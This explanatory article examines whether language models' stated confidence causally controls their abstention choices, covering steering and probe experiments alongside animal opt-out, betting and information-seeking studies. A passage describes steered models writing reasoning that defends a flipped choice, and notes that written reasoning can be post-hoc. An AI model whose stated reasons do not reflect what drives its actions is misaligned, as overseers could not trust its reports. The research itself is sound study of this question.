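# Testing whether language models' self-reports control their behavior

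## How a model's statements and its choices can be linked

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model can make statements about itself, called self-reports, for example that it is 90% sure or that it prefers one task to another. Even when a self-report closely matches what the model does next, it may or may not have helped cause that behavior.

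*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,000 obscure questions. One asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate" as options, of which Sugeno is correct. Each model first picked one of the four options. In a separate exchange, it saw the question again with its own pick and rated how likely the pick was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it got the question with a fifth option, to abstain. This is an opt-out task, a format that animal researchers devised for subjects that cannot say how sure they are. A model that rates its pick near the bottom of the scale and then abstains seems to have recognized that it didn't know the answer and acted on that. OpenAI's GPT-4o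 abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and all four models abstained more often on questions where they had given low ratings.

Models do not always abstain when they should. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a prompt telling an open model to give the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

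### Tokens, words and internal states

A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything the model has written in a conversation, like the user's words, is therefore input to what it writes next. If a model writes "I'm not sure" and must then choose between an answer and option 5, it computes the probabilities for that choice from text that includes the admission.

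For a prompt Q, a report R and a choice A, the probability of the whole sequence is

p(R, A | Q) = p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R).

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the same breakdown for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. The formula allows the choice to depend on the report, but the last factor may be the same for every R. The formula also applies only when the report and the choice are in the same text. In the award experiment, the model gave its rating in a separate exchange, and the prompt that offered option 5 did not include it. The written rating therefore cannot have influenced that choice, and whatever linked the two must have been something else.

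One possible link is the model's internal state. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and it can use the activations at earlier tokens when it processes later ones. These activations hold information that the text does not show. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and found information about confidence at the line break just after an answer, before any request for a rating. When they inserted the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

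A statement and the internal state it expresses are different things, and either could affect behavior. A person who says "I'm hungry" and walks to the kitchen goes there because of the hunger. The statement is true, but the person would have gone without saying it. Similarly, a model may abstain because of the uncertainty it reports, while the sentence "I'm unsure" has no effect on that choice. Experimenters can test this by editing the sentence while leaving the earlier state unchanged. Activations depend only on the text up to their own position, so changing "unsure" to "sure" doesn't alter anything the model computed while reading the question.

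### Measuring confidence and changing it

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states, in words or numbers, when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The experimenter computes log-probability confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. If a model puts a probability of 0.6 on the token "2" when it answers the award question, its log-probability confidence in that option is 0.6, regardless of the confidence it would state. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the two kinds explicit and implicit, and note that implicit confidence is usually better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

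A confidence measure can be judged by its calibration and by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, that share of answers is right, such as 75% of the answers with 75% confidence. AUROC measures the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% every time has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Good ranking with poor calibration is easier to repair. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the award-question team divided the scores behind them by 4.1, a constant fitted on separate questions. This correction changes the level of confidence and is not meant to change the ranking. AUROC works for any score and any yes-or-no outcome, so it can also measure how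 well stated confidence predicts abstention.

Finding causes requires an intervention, such as activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. For the award questions, Kumaran and colleagues ranked trials by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations over 25 trials with a large gap and over 25 with a small one, then subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average. Adding the resulting vector made Gemma 3 abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

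Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, changes the model itself, whereas steering lasts only for a single run. An experimenter can train what the model states and check whether its behavior follows, or do the reverse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used about 2,300 trivia questions to train some copies of a small open model on the decision to answer or abstain, and other copies on the confidence they state.

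### Four causal structures

Suppose that "unsure" and abstention go together in some model. At least four arrangements would produce that pattern.

The model's report may affect its choice. In that case, writing "I'm unsure" adds those words to the text the model is continuing, which makes it more likely to abstain than if it had written "I'm sure" about the same question.

An internal state may cause both the model's report and its choice. For example, when the model fails to retrieve the winner of the award, the resulting uncertainty lowers its rating and separately makes it more likely to choose option 5. The report and the choice then agree because they have a common cause, though neither affects the other.

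Cues in the prompt may also cause both the statement and the choice, without the model monitoring its knowledge at all. An obscure topic or an instruction to be careful could make a model hedge and abstain whether or not it knows the answer. Wording can change choices substantially. When Moon added one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention across twelve versions of small open models rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence that the prompt required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Wording can also change self-reports. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites studies in which models' questionnaire answers shifted with the order and labels of the options. The same instruction can affect both reports and choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*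 (2026), steering vectors built from task instructions changed what models said about their own risk-taking in 24 of 32 comparisons, and the risks they took in 11 of 16.

Finally, a settled disposition to act may cause the report. The model is already going to abstain, and it says "unsure" because of that.

Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and using the result to guide behavior. It does not require a model's statements to affect its behavior. If an internal state of uncertainty controlled when a model declined to answer, that would qualify even if the model never mentioned it, but declining only because a topic looked obscure would not. Researchers use the word more loosely, and in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition for language models.

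The scheme has a precedent in work on written reasoning. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as three variables. They changed the instruction or the reasoning while holding the other fixed, and measured the effect on the answer. On school word problems, corrupting the numbers in GPT-3.5's reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a misleading hint in the instruction made no difference. On sums of long numbers, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by less than two points, while the misleading hint lowered it from 78% to 23%. This suggests that the answer depended on the written reasoning in the word problems but hardly did in the sums.

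Fu, Bao and colleagues ran similar tests on later models in *Correlation or Causation* (2025). GPT-4 also added correctly when the steps were corrupted, but the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. So the structure can differ between models on one task and between tasks in one model, and a result about confidence in trivia may not carry over to stated preferences. A choice might also have mixed causes, with an internal state mostly determining it and the report having a small influence.

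### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions it knows the answer to and 100 it doesn't. It says "sure" on 90 of the known questions and 20 of the unknown ones. It abstains on 10% of the known questions and 80% of the unknown ones, and within each group this rate is the same whether or not it said "sure".

| | Known questions | Unknown questions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "sure" | 90, abstains on 9 | 20, abstains on 16 | 25 of 110 (23%) |
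| Says "unsure" | 10, abstains on 1 | 80, abstains on 64 | 65 of 90 (72%) |

Someone who sees only the model's statements and choices will find that it abstains about three times as often after saying "unsure". The report predicts abstention with an AUROC of about 0.75, but by construction it has no effect on abstention. The abstention rates differ because the model says "unsure" mostly on questions whose answers it does not know, and it abstains more often on those questions.

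Suppose the experimenter now tosses a coin for each question and writes "sure" or "unsure" into the conversation in place of the model's own statement. Each group then has about 50 known and 50 unknown questions. In each group, the model abstains on 5 of the known questions and 40 of the unknown ones, so the abstention rate is 45% in both and the gap disappears.

In a second hypothetical model, the reports do affect whether the model abstains. On questions it knows, it abstains 10% of the time after "sure" and 30% after "unsure". On questions it doesn't know, the rates are 60% and 80%. When the model gives its own reports, it abstains 19% of the time after "sure" and 74% after "unsure". This 55-point gap is close to the 50-point gap in the model whose reports had no effect, so the two models look much alike. When a coin toss decides the report instead, the second model abstains 35% of the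 time after "sure" and 55% after "unsure", which shows the 20-point effect of the report itself.

An experimenter can see this without changing the report by comparing questions on which the model's knowledge is the same. Among the known questions in the table, the model abstains on 10% after either statement. But this comparison requires knowing what the model knows, and in practice experimenters have only proxies for that. A correct answer may be a lucky guess, and log-probability confidence captures only part of the model's uncertainty. If verbal confidence still predicts abstention after a statistical correction for log-probability confidence, the remaining association may come from some state that the correction missed. This association remained in all four models that answered the award questions, and there it must have had a source of this kind, because the stated confidence was not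 in the prompt when the models chose whether to abstain.

### Separating the other three

An equal rate of 45% in both groups would rule out an effect of the words. It would not show whether the choice came from an internal state, a prompt cue or a settled disposition, because replacing the words would not change the choice in any of these cases. Distinguishing between each pair of these explanations requires a separate intervention.

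| Pair | Intervention | Result that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Report affects choice, against any of the others | Replace the report at random before the choice | The choice moves only if the report affects it |
| Internal state or prompt cue | Keep the prompt the same and change what the model knows | Report and choice both move if a state of knowledge causes them, and neither moves if a cue does |
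| Internal state or settled disposition | Change the cost of a wrong answer and leave the question alone | Stated confidence follows the changed willingness to answer only if the disposition causes the report |
| Prompt cue or settled disposition | Keep the prompt the same and push the decision by steering, before the report | The report follows only if the disposition causes it |

An experimenter could directly change what a model knows by fine-tuning it on the answers to half the questions, then ask all of them in the same words. Steering the model's uncertainty with a vector is quicker, but the vector may change what the model says about its uncertainty directly, rather than by changing the uncertainty itself. This problem is known as causal bypassing.

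An internal state of uncertainty and a disposition to abstain are the hardest to distinguish, since they normally rise and fall together. For example, the steering vector from the award questions was built from trials ranked partly by the probability of abstaining, so it may represent a leaning toward abstention as well as the intended confidence. Varying the penalty for wrong answers should help, because it should change a model's willingness to answer without changing its confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. Stated confidence hardly changed, as one would expect of a report on knowledge,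 but abstention hardly changed either, so the test could not distinguish uncertainty from a disposition to abstain.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that verbal confidence in eight models predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a sign of readiness to commit, which leans toward the disposition. The paper traces both the stated rating and the later decision to a shared internal state, and does not claim that the rating causes the decision, so its account is somewhere between the two structures.

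Experiments on tool use, where a model must choose whether to call an outside program, give more direct evidence that a decision can shape the text that precedes it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on two small reasoning models. It predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the models wrote any reasoning. Steering the activations along the direction of the decision flipped between 11% and 79% of choices at the strongest setting, depending on the model and the test, while a vector from an unrelated task flipped none. In one case, the user wanted to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

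The written reasoning often defended the flipped choice, much as the disposition structure predicts. But the team applied the vector throughout the reasoning, not just before it, so the experiment does not show that an early decision alone produced the later text. The text was also an argument about the task, not quite a statement of confidence.

Probe results also need careful interpretation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a probe that predicts an answer early may be detecting something like the plausibility of the claim in question, which then leads to the answer, rather than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals of the final answer from signals of whichever candidate the model is about to name next. In its puzzles, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer no better than chance.

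Not all systems decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that must choose whether to intervene or hold back. When the model answered directly, a probe could detect the decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model reasoned first, the decision stayed hard to detect until near the end of the reasoning, so the written reasoning may have helped form it.

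## Opt-out, betting and information-seeking experiments with animals

Psychologists usually study metacognition in people by asking them what they know and how sure they are. Animals cannot answer such questions, so researchers have to judge from behavior whether a dolphin or a monkey monitors its own knowledge. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), most studies have used one of three behaviors: avoiding a difficult problem, looking for missing information, or betting on having answered correctly.

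People also opt out, bet and seek information, and experimenters can compare this behavior with what they say. *Dolphins on the Witness Stand* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2003) describes memory experiments in which some people had to answer every question and others could withhold answers they felt unsure about. Those who could withhold answers were considerably more accurate in the ones they gave, and they withheld more when the incentives for accuracy were stronger. An animal that is allowed to skip questions can show the same improvement without giving a verbal report.

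In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton says that a laboratory test of this kind needs a main task that the experimenter can score, with some successes and some failures, and a second behavior, such as skipping a trial, from which one could infer that the animal is monitoring its own knowledge. The experimenter then checks whether the animal skips the trials it would have failed. The check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the animal knows instead of inferring it from mistakes.

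### Skipping a hard discrimination

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin named Natua heard a tone and touched one paddle if the tone was high and another if it was low. The high tone was always 2,100 Hz and was played in half of the trials. The low tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, so some were easy to tell from the high tone and others were nearly identical to it.

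Once Natua had learned this, the experimenters added a third paddle, which ended the trial and started an easy one with a 1,200 Hz tone. Pressing it earned no fish by itself. It wasted time after an easy tone, but was better than risking a mistake after a tone that Natua could not classify.

Natua began to confuse the tones at about 2,080 Hz and used the third paddle most at around 2,085 Hz (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*). The evidence for monitoring is that Natua opted out most where errors were likely. If Natua had pressed the third paddle out of boredom or a liking for easy trials, the presses would have been spread over all the tones. Human listeners who did the same task behaved almost identically, opting out sparingly and mostly on the tones they could not tell apart.

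Natua also hesitated on some trials, swimming slowly, waggling his head or working his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviors, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same way as his use of the third paddle. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming treats the hesitation as support for the view that Natua felt uncertain. Hampton is more cautious, because an animal that does not know how to respond will be slow whether or not it registers its own ignorance. The hesitation shows that the near-threshold trials were different for the dolphin, but not that he was monitoring his own mental state.

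In 1997 Smith's group reported a visual version with rhesus monkeys, which judged how densely pixels filled a box on a screen. In a later variant, a macaque saw 60 levels of density and had to call the lower 30 "sparse" and the upper 30 "dense". It got food for a correct response and a timeout for a wrong one. It could also respond "uncertain", which brought up the next trial without food or feedback. Over about 3,000 trials, the macaque used the "uncertain" response most around levels 30 and 31, where the two categories met.

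In both the tone and pixel tasks, a trial's difficulty depends on a physical property of the stimulus, so an animal might learn to avoid certain tones or densities that rarely earn a reward. A 1998 experiment by the same group is less open to this objection. Two monkeys saw four random polygons in a row and then either judged whether a test polygon had been among them or declined the trial. Monkeys, like people, remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The polygons appeared in random positions, and nothing about the test polygon showed where in the list it had been, but the monkeys declined more often when it came from the middle.

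Abel and Baker both declined most often when the test polygon had not been on the list. That made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but Baker was usually right on them and gave up rewards by declining.

### Declining a memory test before seeing it

Hampton (2001) changed the procedure so that rhesus monkeys chose whether to take a test before seeing it. Crystal writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019) that researchers came to regard this method as the gold standard.

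In Hampton's experiment, a monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, and then the picture disappeared. After a delay, two icons appeared, one for taking a memory test and one for declining it. If the monkey took the test, it saw four pictures and earned a peanut only if it touched the one from the start of the trial. If it declined, it always got a food it liked less. On other trials only the icon for taking the test appeared, so the monkey had no choice. During training, Hampton had lengthened the delay until the monkeys got some tests right and some wrong, because a monkey that always remembers has no reason to decline.

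The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. The method relies on this comparison, and an invented example shows why it works. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 of 100 trials and guesses among the four options on the other 40. If it has to take every test, it gets 60 right from memory and about 10 by luck, for a score of about 70%.

| How the monkey uses the option | Tests taken | Right | Accuracy on chosen tests |
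|---|---|---|---|
| Declines whenever it has forgotten | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Declines 40 trials at random | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Both monkeys decline tests equally often, so the rate of declining doesn't show whether either one monitors its memory. Only the monkey whose declining depends on its memory does better on tests it chooses than on tests it is forced to take. Declining when it has forgotten is also sensible, since a guess wins the peanut only one time in four.

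The comparison also gives an estimate of something nobody observes directly, namely how the animal would have done on the tests it declined. If it takes a share t of the tests, is right on a proportion C of those, and would have been right on a proportion D of the rest, its accuracy on forced tests should be

F = tC + (1 − t)D.

In the example, F is 0.7, t is 0.6 and C is 1, so D is 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing among four pictures. The formula assumes that having no choice does not itself change how well the animal performs.

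Hampton then manipulated memory directly by showing no picture at the start of occasional, otherwise normal trials, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. They overwhelmingly declined these tests, and Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, notes that from the first session they declined more often than on normal trials. Smith and colleagues point out that this held even when the delay was the same length on both kinds of trial, so the monkeys were not just declining after long waits. When Hampton varied the delay, they declined more often after longer ones, but they sometimes took the test even after a very long delay, and then tended to get it right.

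These trials without a picture are the closest animal equivalent of changing what a subject knows while keeping the question the same. They are stronger evidence than the choices on ordinary trials because the experimenter can be certain that the monkey has no memory of a picture.

### Rats and pigeons

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the method for rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 seconds or more). Before the response levers appeared, the rat poked its nose into one of two holes to take or decline the test. On a third of the trials, only the hole for taking the test was available. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three.

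Foote and Crystal reported the same two patterns in rats as in the monkeys. The rats declined the test more often when the noise's length was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell on these difficult noises, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. *Metacognition in the Rat*, a critical LessWrong post with the same title as the study, notes that five of the eight rats took the test about 98% of the time. Foote and Crystal thought these five had not learned what the holes did. The post offers a simpler explanation. A rat that guesses between the two levers is right half the time and earns three pellets on average, the same as for declining. Any knowledge of the right answer makes taking the test better, so never declining is optimal.

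That leaves three rats, and the difference between their chosen and forced tests is suspiciously large. On the hardest noises, they were right about 75% of the time when they chose the test and slightly less than 50% when forced to take it. The rat that declined most often did so on about 70% of these trials. If it was right on 75% of the tests it took and would only have guessed on the others, its forced accuracy should have been 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 58%. The rats that declined less should have scored higher still. So either the forced trials disturbed the rats, for example because the usual option was missing, or three animals are too few for a reliable estimate. Either way, one cannot attribute the whole difference to skill in choosing tests. Crystal has since moved away from the original interpretation for a different reason, which is that models without any metacognition can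 produce both patterns.

Pigeons have mostly failed such tests. In 1999, Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth gave pigeons an early version of the memory test, and the results depended on when the birds could opt out. In the first experiment, the safe option was available together with the test. Crystal describes the paper as suggesting that pigeons may show signs of metacognition. But when the birds had to decide before they saw the test, they did not show the pattern that Hampton's monkeys later did. Work by Sutton and Shettleworth in 2008 cast more doubt on whether pigeons monitor their memory.

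A negative result like this shows that the pattern does not appear automatically whenever an animal with a fading memory has a safe alternative. It is weaker evidence that pigeons lack metacognition, because a bird could be aware that it has forgotten and still not learn what the safe option is for, much as Foote and Crystal supposed of their five rats.

### Betting and waiting

An animal can also express confidence after it has answered. In the betting version that Scientific American describes, the animal picks an answer and then either bets the reward on it or takes a small, guaranteed snack. Macaques take the risky bet more often when they are right. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys, for instance, wagered tokens on answers they had just given.

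In a 2008 study, Adam Kepecs and colleagues used rats' waiting time as the stake. A rat smelled a mixture of two odors and went to a port on the left or the right, depending on which odor was stronger. A correct choice earned water after a delay, so at first the rat had no sign of whether it had been right. It could keep waiting, or leave and start a new trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was probably correct, so a rat that can judge its own choices should give up sooner on the doubtful ones.

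Giving up more often on difficult mixtures would be weak evidence of confidence, since a rat could have learned which smells tend to go unrewarded. Confidence should produce a more specific pattern, which a small calculation can show. In this calculation, the rat's impression of a mixture is a number, positive for one odor and negative for the other, equal to the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The rat goes right if the number is positive and left if it is negative. The further the number is from zero, the more strongly it supports the choice. The average distances from zero are as follows for a clear mixture with a true value of 2 and a nearly even one with a true value of 0.2.

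| | Clear mixture | Nearly even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| After a right choice | 2.06 | 0.88 |
| After a wrong choice | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The rat's confidence should be higher for the clear mixture than for a less clear one when it is right, and lower when it is wrong. This is because noise rarely pushes the impression of a clear mixture across zero, and when it does, usually only a little way past.

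The rats' behavior showed this crossed pattern. The clearer the mixture, the less often they abandoned the wait after a correct choice and the more often they abandoned it after an error. The mixture alone cannot explain this, because rats given the same mixture behaved differently depending on whether they had chosen correctly. The team also recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and their firing during the wait followed the same pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Foote and Crystal's that something inside a rat tracks the quality of its decisions. But the calculation needs only an impression of the odor and its distance from a boundary, and some researchers would want more than that before calling it metacognition.

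### Looking before choosing

In information-seeking tasks, the animal can get information it lacks by making some effort. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised the best-known one in 2001 for children, chimpanzees and orangutans. An experimenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the subject and sometimes behind a barrier. The subject could choose only one tube, but it could first bend down and look through them. If it looked mainly when it had not seen where the food was put, that would suggest it could tell whether it knew the food's location.

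The children, chimpanzees and orangutans all did this, and later studies found the same in bonobos and gorillas. Rhesus monkeys also did so in a 2004 experiment by Hampton and colleagues, which used few critical trials so that the monkeys had little opportunity to learn when looking helped. The results for capuchin monkeys were mixed. Scientific American reported another test with tubes, in which 27 of 30 monkeys first peered into the gap from which they could check both tubes when they did not know where the food was, compared with 13 when they had seen it go in.

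Subias and colleagues describe a version of the tube experiment in which the experimenter rattled the tube containing the food. Apes that could use this sound to locate food looked less often after hearing it, even though they still could not see the food. This counts against the idea that an ape searches until it sees food and then takes it. Their review also describes language-trained chimpanzees that had to name an item in a closed box. When they did not know what was inside, they checked before naming it.

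The evidence for rats is again less clear. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* compared a memory task, in which rats had to look behind them for information, with a simple reaction task, in which they did not. The rats looked back much more often in the memory task. This shows that they looked back when it was useful, but a rat could learn that one task requires looking back without registering what it knows on any particular trial.

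Foote's doctoral experiment addressed that problem by reversing the chosen-versus-forced comparison. Rats again classified noises as short or long, but on some trials they could choose to hear the noise a second time before answering. On other trials they had to hear it again, or had to answer immediately. If rats ask for a repeat when they are doing badly, their accuracy on difficult noises should be higher after forced repeats than after chosen ones, because forced repeats also occur when they are doing well. Foote found this pattern and concluded that rats have metacognition. When Foote and Crystal published the work in 2012, they were less confident, writing that other parts of the data did not fit metacognition and that the results called the earlier findings on rats into question.

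### Why the opt-out response is itself the report

Researchers often describe these responses as substitutes for speech. Goldsmith and Koriat treat the "uncertain" response as a withheld answer, equivalent to "don't know". *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* similarly suggests that when a monkey touches the icon to decline a test, this may be equivalent to a person saying "I do not remember".

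But touching the icon is also the choice, because it ends the trial and determines what the monkey eats. The monkey therefore makes no separate report that could affect its choice, whereas an experimenter can edit a language model's written report and leave its choice free to vary.

These tests can show that an internal state, such as the presence or weakness of a memory, guides the choice, but what the animal is aware of is still open to dispute. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey might be uncertain, and act well because of it, without knowing that it is uncertain. Experiments on the brain can separate a memory from the judgment about it. In several studies that the review describes, monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex behaved as if they did not know things that they did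 know. The fault lay between their knowledge and their use of it, which is where one would look for metacognition, but these studies did not involve a separate statement either.

Natua's hesitation, seen in his head-waggling, comes closest to a second signal of uncertainty besides pressing the paddle. But nobody altered the hesitation to see whether his paddle presses changed, and the two would have been just as closely correlated if a single state of uncertainty had produced both.

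If a language model abstains on questions it would get wrong, and the wording of the questions cannot explain why, this is the same kind of evidence that Hampton obtained from monkeys. This evidence does not show whether what the model says about its confidence affects its decision to abstain.

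## Associative explanations of the animal results, and the controls against them

An animal that skips the trials it would fail must be responding to something correlated with failure. Hampton distinguishes information that any onlooker could use from information that only the animal has. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She can judge from her training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask, and the friend could judge about as well. But if a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to try to recall it, and only she can tell whether she has succeeded. A monkey that seems to be checking its memory may instead be using information that an onlooker also has.

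### What an animal could be using

Environmental cues are features of the stimulus or the situation that predict failure, such as the tones just under 2,100 Hz that Natua, the dolphin, often got wrong. Time can also be a cue. Sutton and Shettleworth's pigeons declined more memory tests after longer delays but did no better on the tests they chose, which suggests that they responded to the length of the wait and not to what they remembered. To check whether Natua relied on such cues, Hampton proposes moving the task to a new range, where the dolphin would have to distinguish tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz from one of 3,100 Hz. A dolphin that had learned to avoid particular pitches would have to learn which of the new ones to avoid, while one that monitored its uncertainty should opt out of the hard new tones at once. The equivalent check for a language model is to test whether the prompt alone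 predicts its choices.

Behavioral cues come from the animal's own actions. Monkeys often look back and forth between pictures before they touch one, and wrong answers tend to take longer than right ones. An animal could learn to opt out when it has been slow. This might explain why the monkey Baker declined many tests on polygons from outside the list even though it usually got them right. If Baker was slow to reject those polygons, its slowness could have prompted it to decline. Hampton suggests checking this against the response times.

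Response competition requires no learning about difficulty. A rat that knows where the food is in a maze goes straight there and does little else on the way. An animal with a strong urge to press one paddle will likewise press it, and is likely to opt out only when that urge is weak. This can happen whenever the opt-out is available at the same time as the answers.

Hampton's fourth category is introspection, in which the animal responds to a private signal such as the weakness of a memory. Animals cannot describe such a signal, so researchers can support this explanation only by excluding the others, and most experiments do not exclude them all. According to Hampton, any of the four could explain the results from Natua and from the monkeys that judged pixel density. The polygon lists rule out environmental cues but not hesitation or competition. Foote and Crystal's rats chose before the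 test, which rules out competition, but they never faced new stimuli and may have learned which durations to avoid.

Hampton's own 2001 experiment controls for these explanations best. His monkeys saw new pictures every day, chose whether to take the test before it appeared, and declined it when there had been no picture to remember. He considers introspection the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because his list of alternatives is incomplete. For example, a monkey might notice from its posture or arousal whether it is attentive, and accept tests when it is. This would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture triggers the attentive state.

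### A model that opts out without monitoring itself

J. David Smith, who had led the dolphin experiment, and three colleagues showed in *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) how much a formal version of response competition can explain. In their model, each answer has a response strength, a number for how strongly the animal tends to give it. This strength is highest for the clearest training examples and falls exponentially with distance from them. Opting out has a low strength that is the same for every stimulus, because its consequence is always the same. On each trial, the animal makes whichever response is strongest.

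Suppose density runs from 0 (sparse) to 10 (dense), with the boundary at 5. Let the strength of "sparse" be 1 at a density of 0 and halve with every two steps, let "dense" mirror it, and let opting out have a strength of 0.3. If the animal has the impression that the density is x, the strengths are

S(x) = 2^(−x/2), D(x) = 2^(−(10 − x)/2) and U = 0.3.

At an impression of 3, "sparse" is the strongest response, at 0.35, so the animal chooses it. At 4, the strength of "sparse" is only 0.25, so the animal opts out, as it does at 5 and 6. At 7, it chooses "dense". The animal therefore opts out around the boundary, even though opting out is no more attractive there than anywhere else.

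The model also does better on chosen tests than on forced ones. Suppose the animal's impression differs from the true density by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each equally often. On forced tests, the animal gives whichever answer is stronger and guesses if the two tie.

| True density | Opts out | Right on chosen tests | Right on forced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
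| 3 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% | 70% |

For example, when the true density is 4, the animal's impression may be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the animal can opt out, it answers only when the impression is 2 or 3, and is right. If it is forced to answer, it is right at 2, 3 and 4, right half the time at 5, and wrong at 6. The model therefore reproduces both results that researchers had treated as signs of metacognition: animals opt out more on harder trials, and they are more accurate on tests they choose than on forced tests, by a margin that grows with difficulty.

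Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals*, built a similar model from payoffs. Their simulated animal has a noisy impression of the stimulus, has learned what each response earns on average given that impression, and chooses the most valuable response. Since Foote and Crystal's rats had no need to decline if they simply wanted the most pellets, the model includes risk aversion, by making A pellets worth A^c to the rat. The best fit had c = 0.46. If p is the chance of being right, a certain three pellets are then better than a chance of six when

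p × 6^0.46 < 3^0.46, or p < 0.73.

The model fit the rats' results imperfectly. It declined too few of the easiest tests and predicted an advantage for chosen tests at every duration, while the rats showed one only on the hardest tests. But it met both criteria for metacognition using only discrimination and reward.

Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* (a separate paper with the same main title) extended Smith's model to Hampton's memory test by replacing distance along a scale with the fading of a memory. Suppose the memory trace of a picture starts at 1 and halves every 25 seconds, while declining has a constant strength of 0.2. After 50 seconds the trace is 0.25 and the monkey takes the test. After 100 seconds it is 0.06 and the monkey declines. If a trial begins without a picture, the most recent trace is from the previous trial and is very weak, so the monkey also declines.

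The payoff model fit the memory results less well. In its basic version, the rate of declining tests rose and then fell as the delay grew, whereas the monkeys' rate kept rising. Jozefowiez and colleagues fixed this by letting the simulated animal use elapsed time as a second cue. One of Hampton's monkeys may have used this cue, since choosing its tests did not make it more accurate when the delays varied. But elapsed time cannot explain the results of the trials without a picture.

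Crystal and Foote's version also has a gap. Hampton's monkeys chose between two icons before they saw the test pictures, so the memory trace could not yet strengthen an answer. It had to make them touch the icon for taking a test. A monkey that does this is using the strength of its memory to predict whether it will succeed, which many people would call monitoring.

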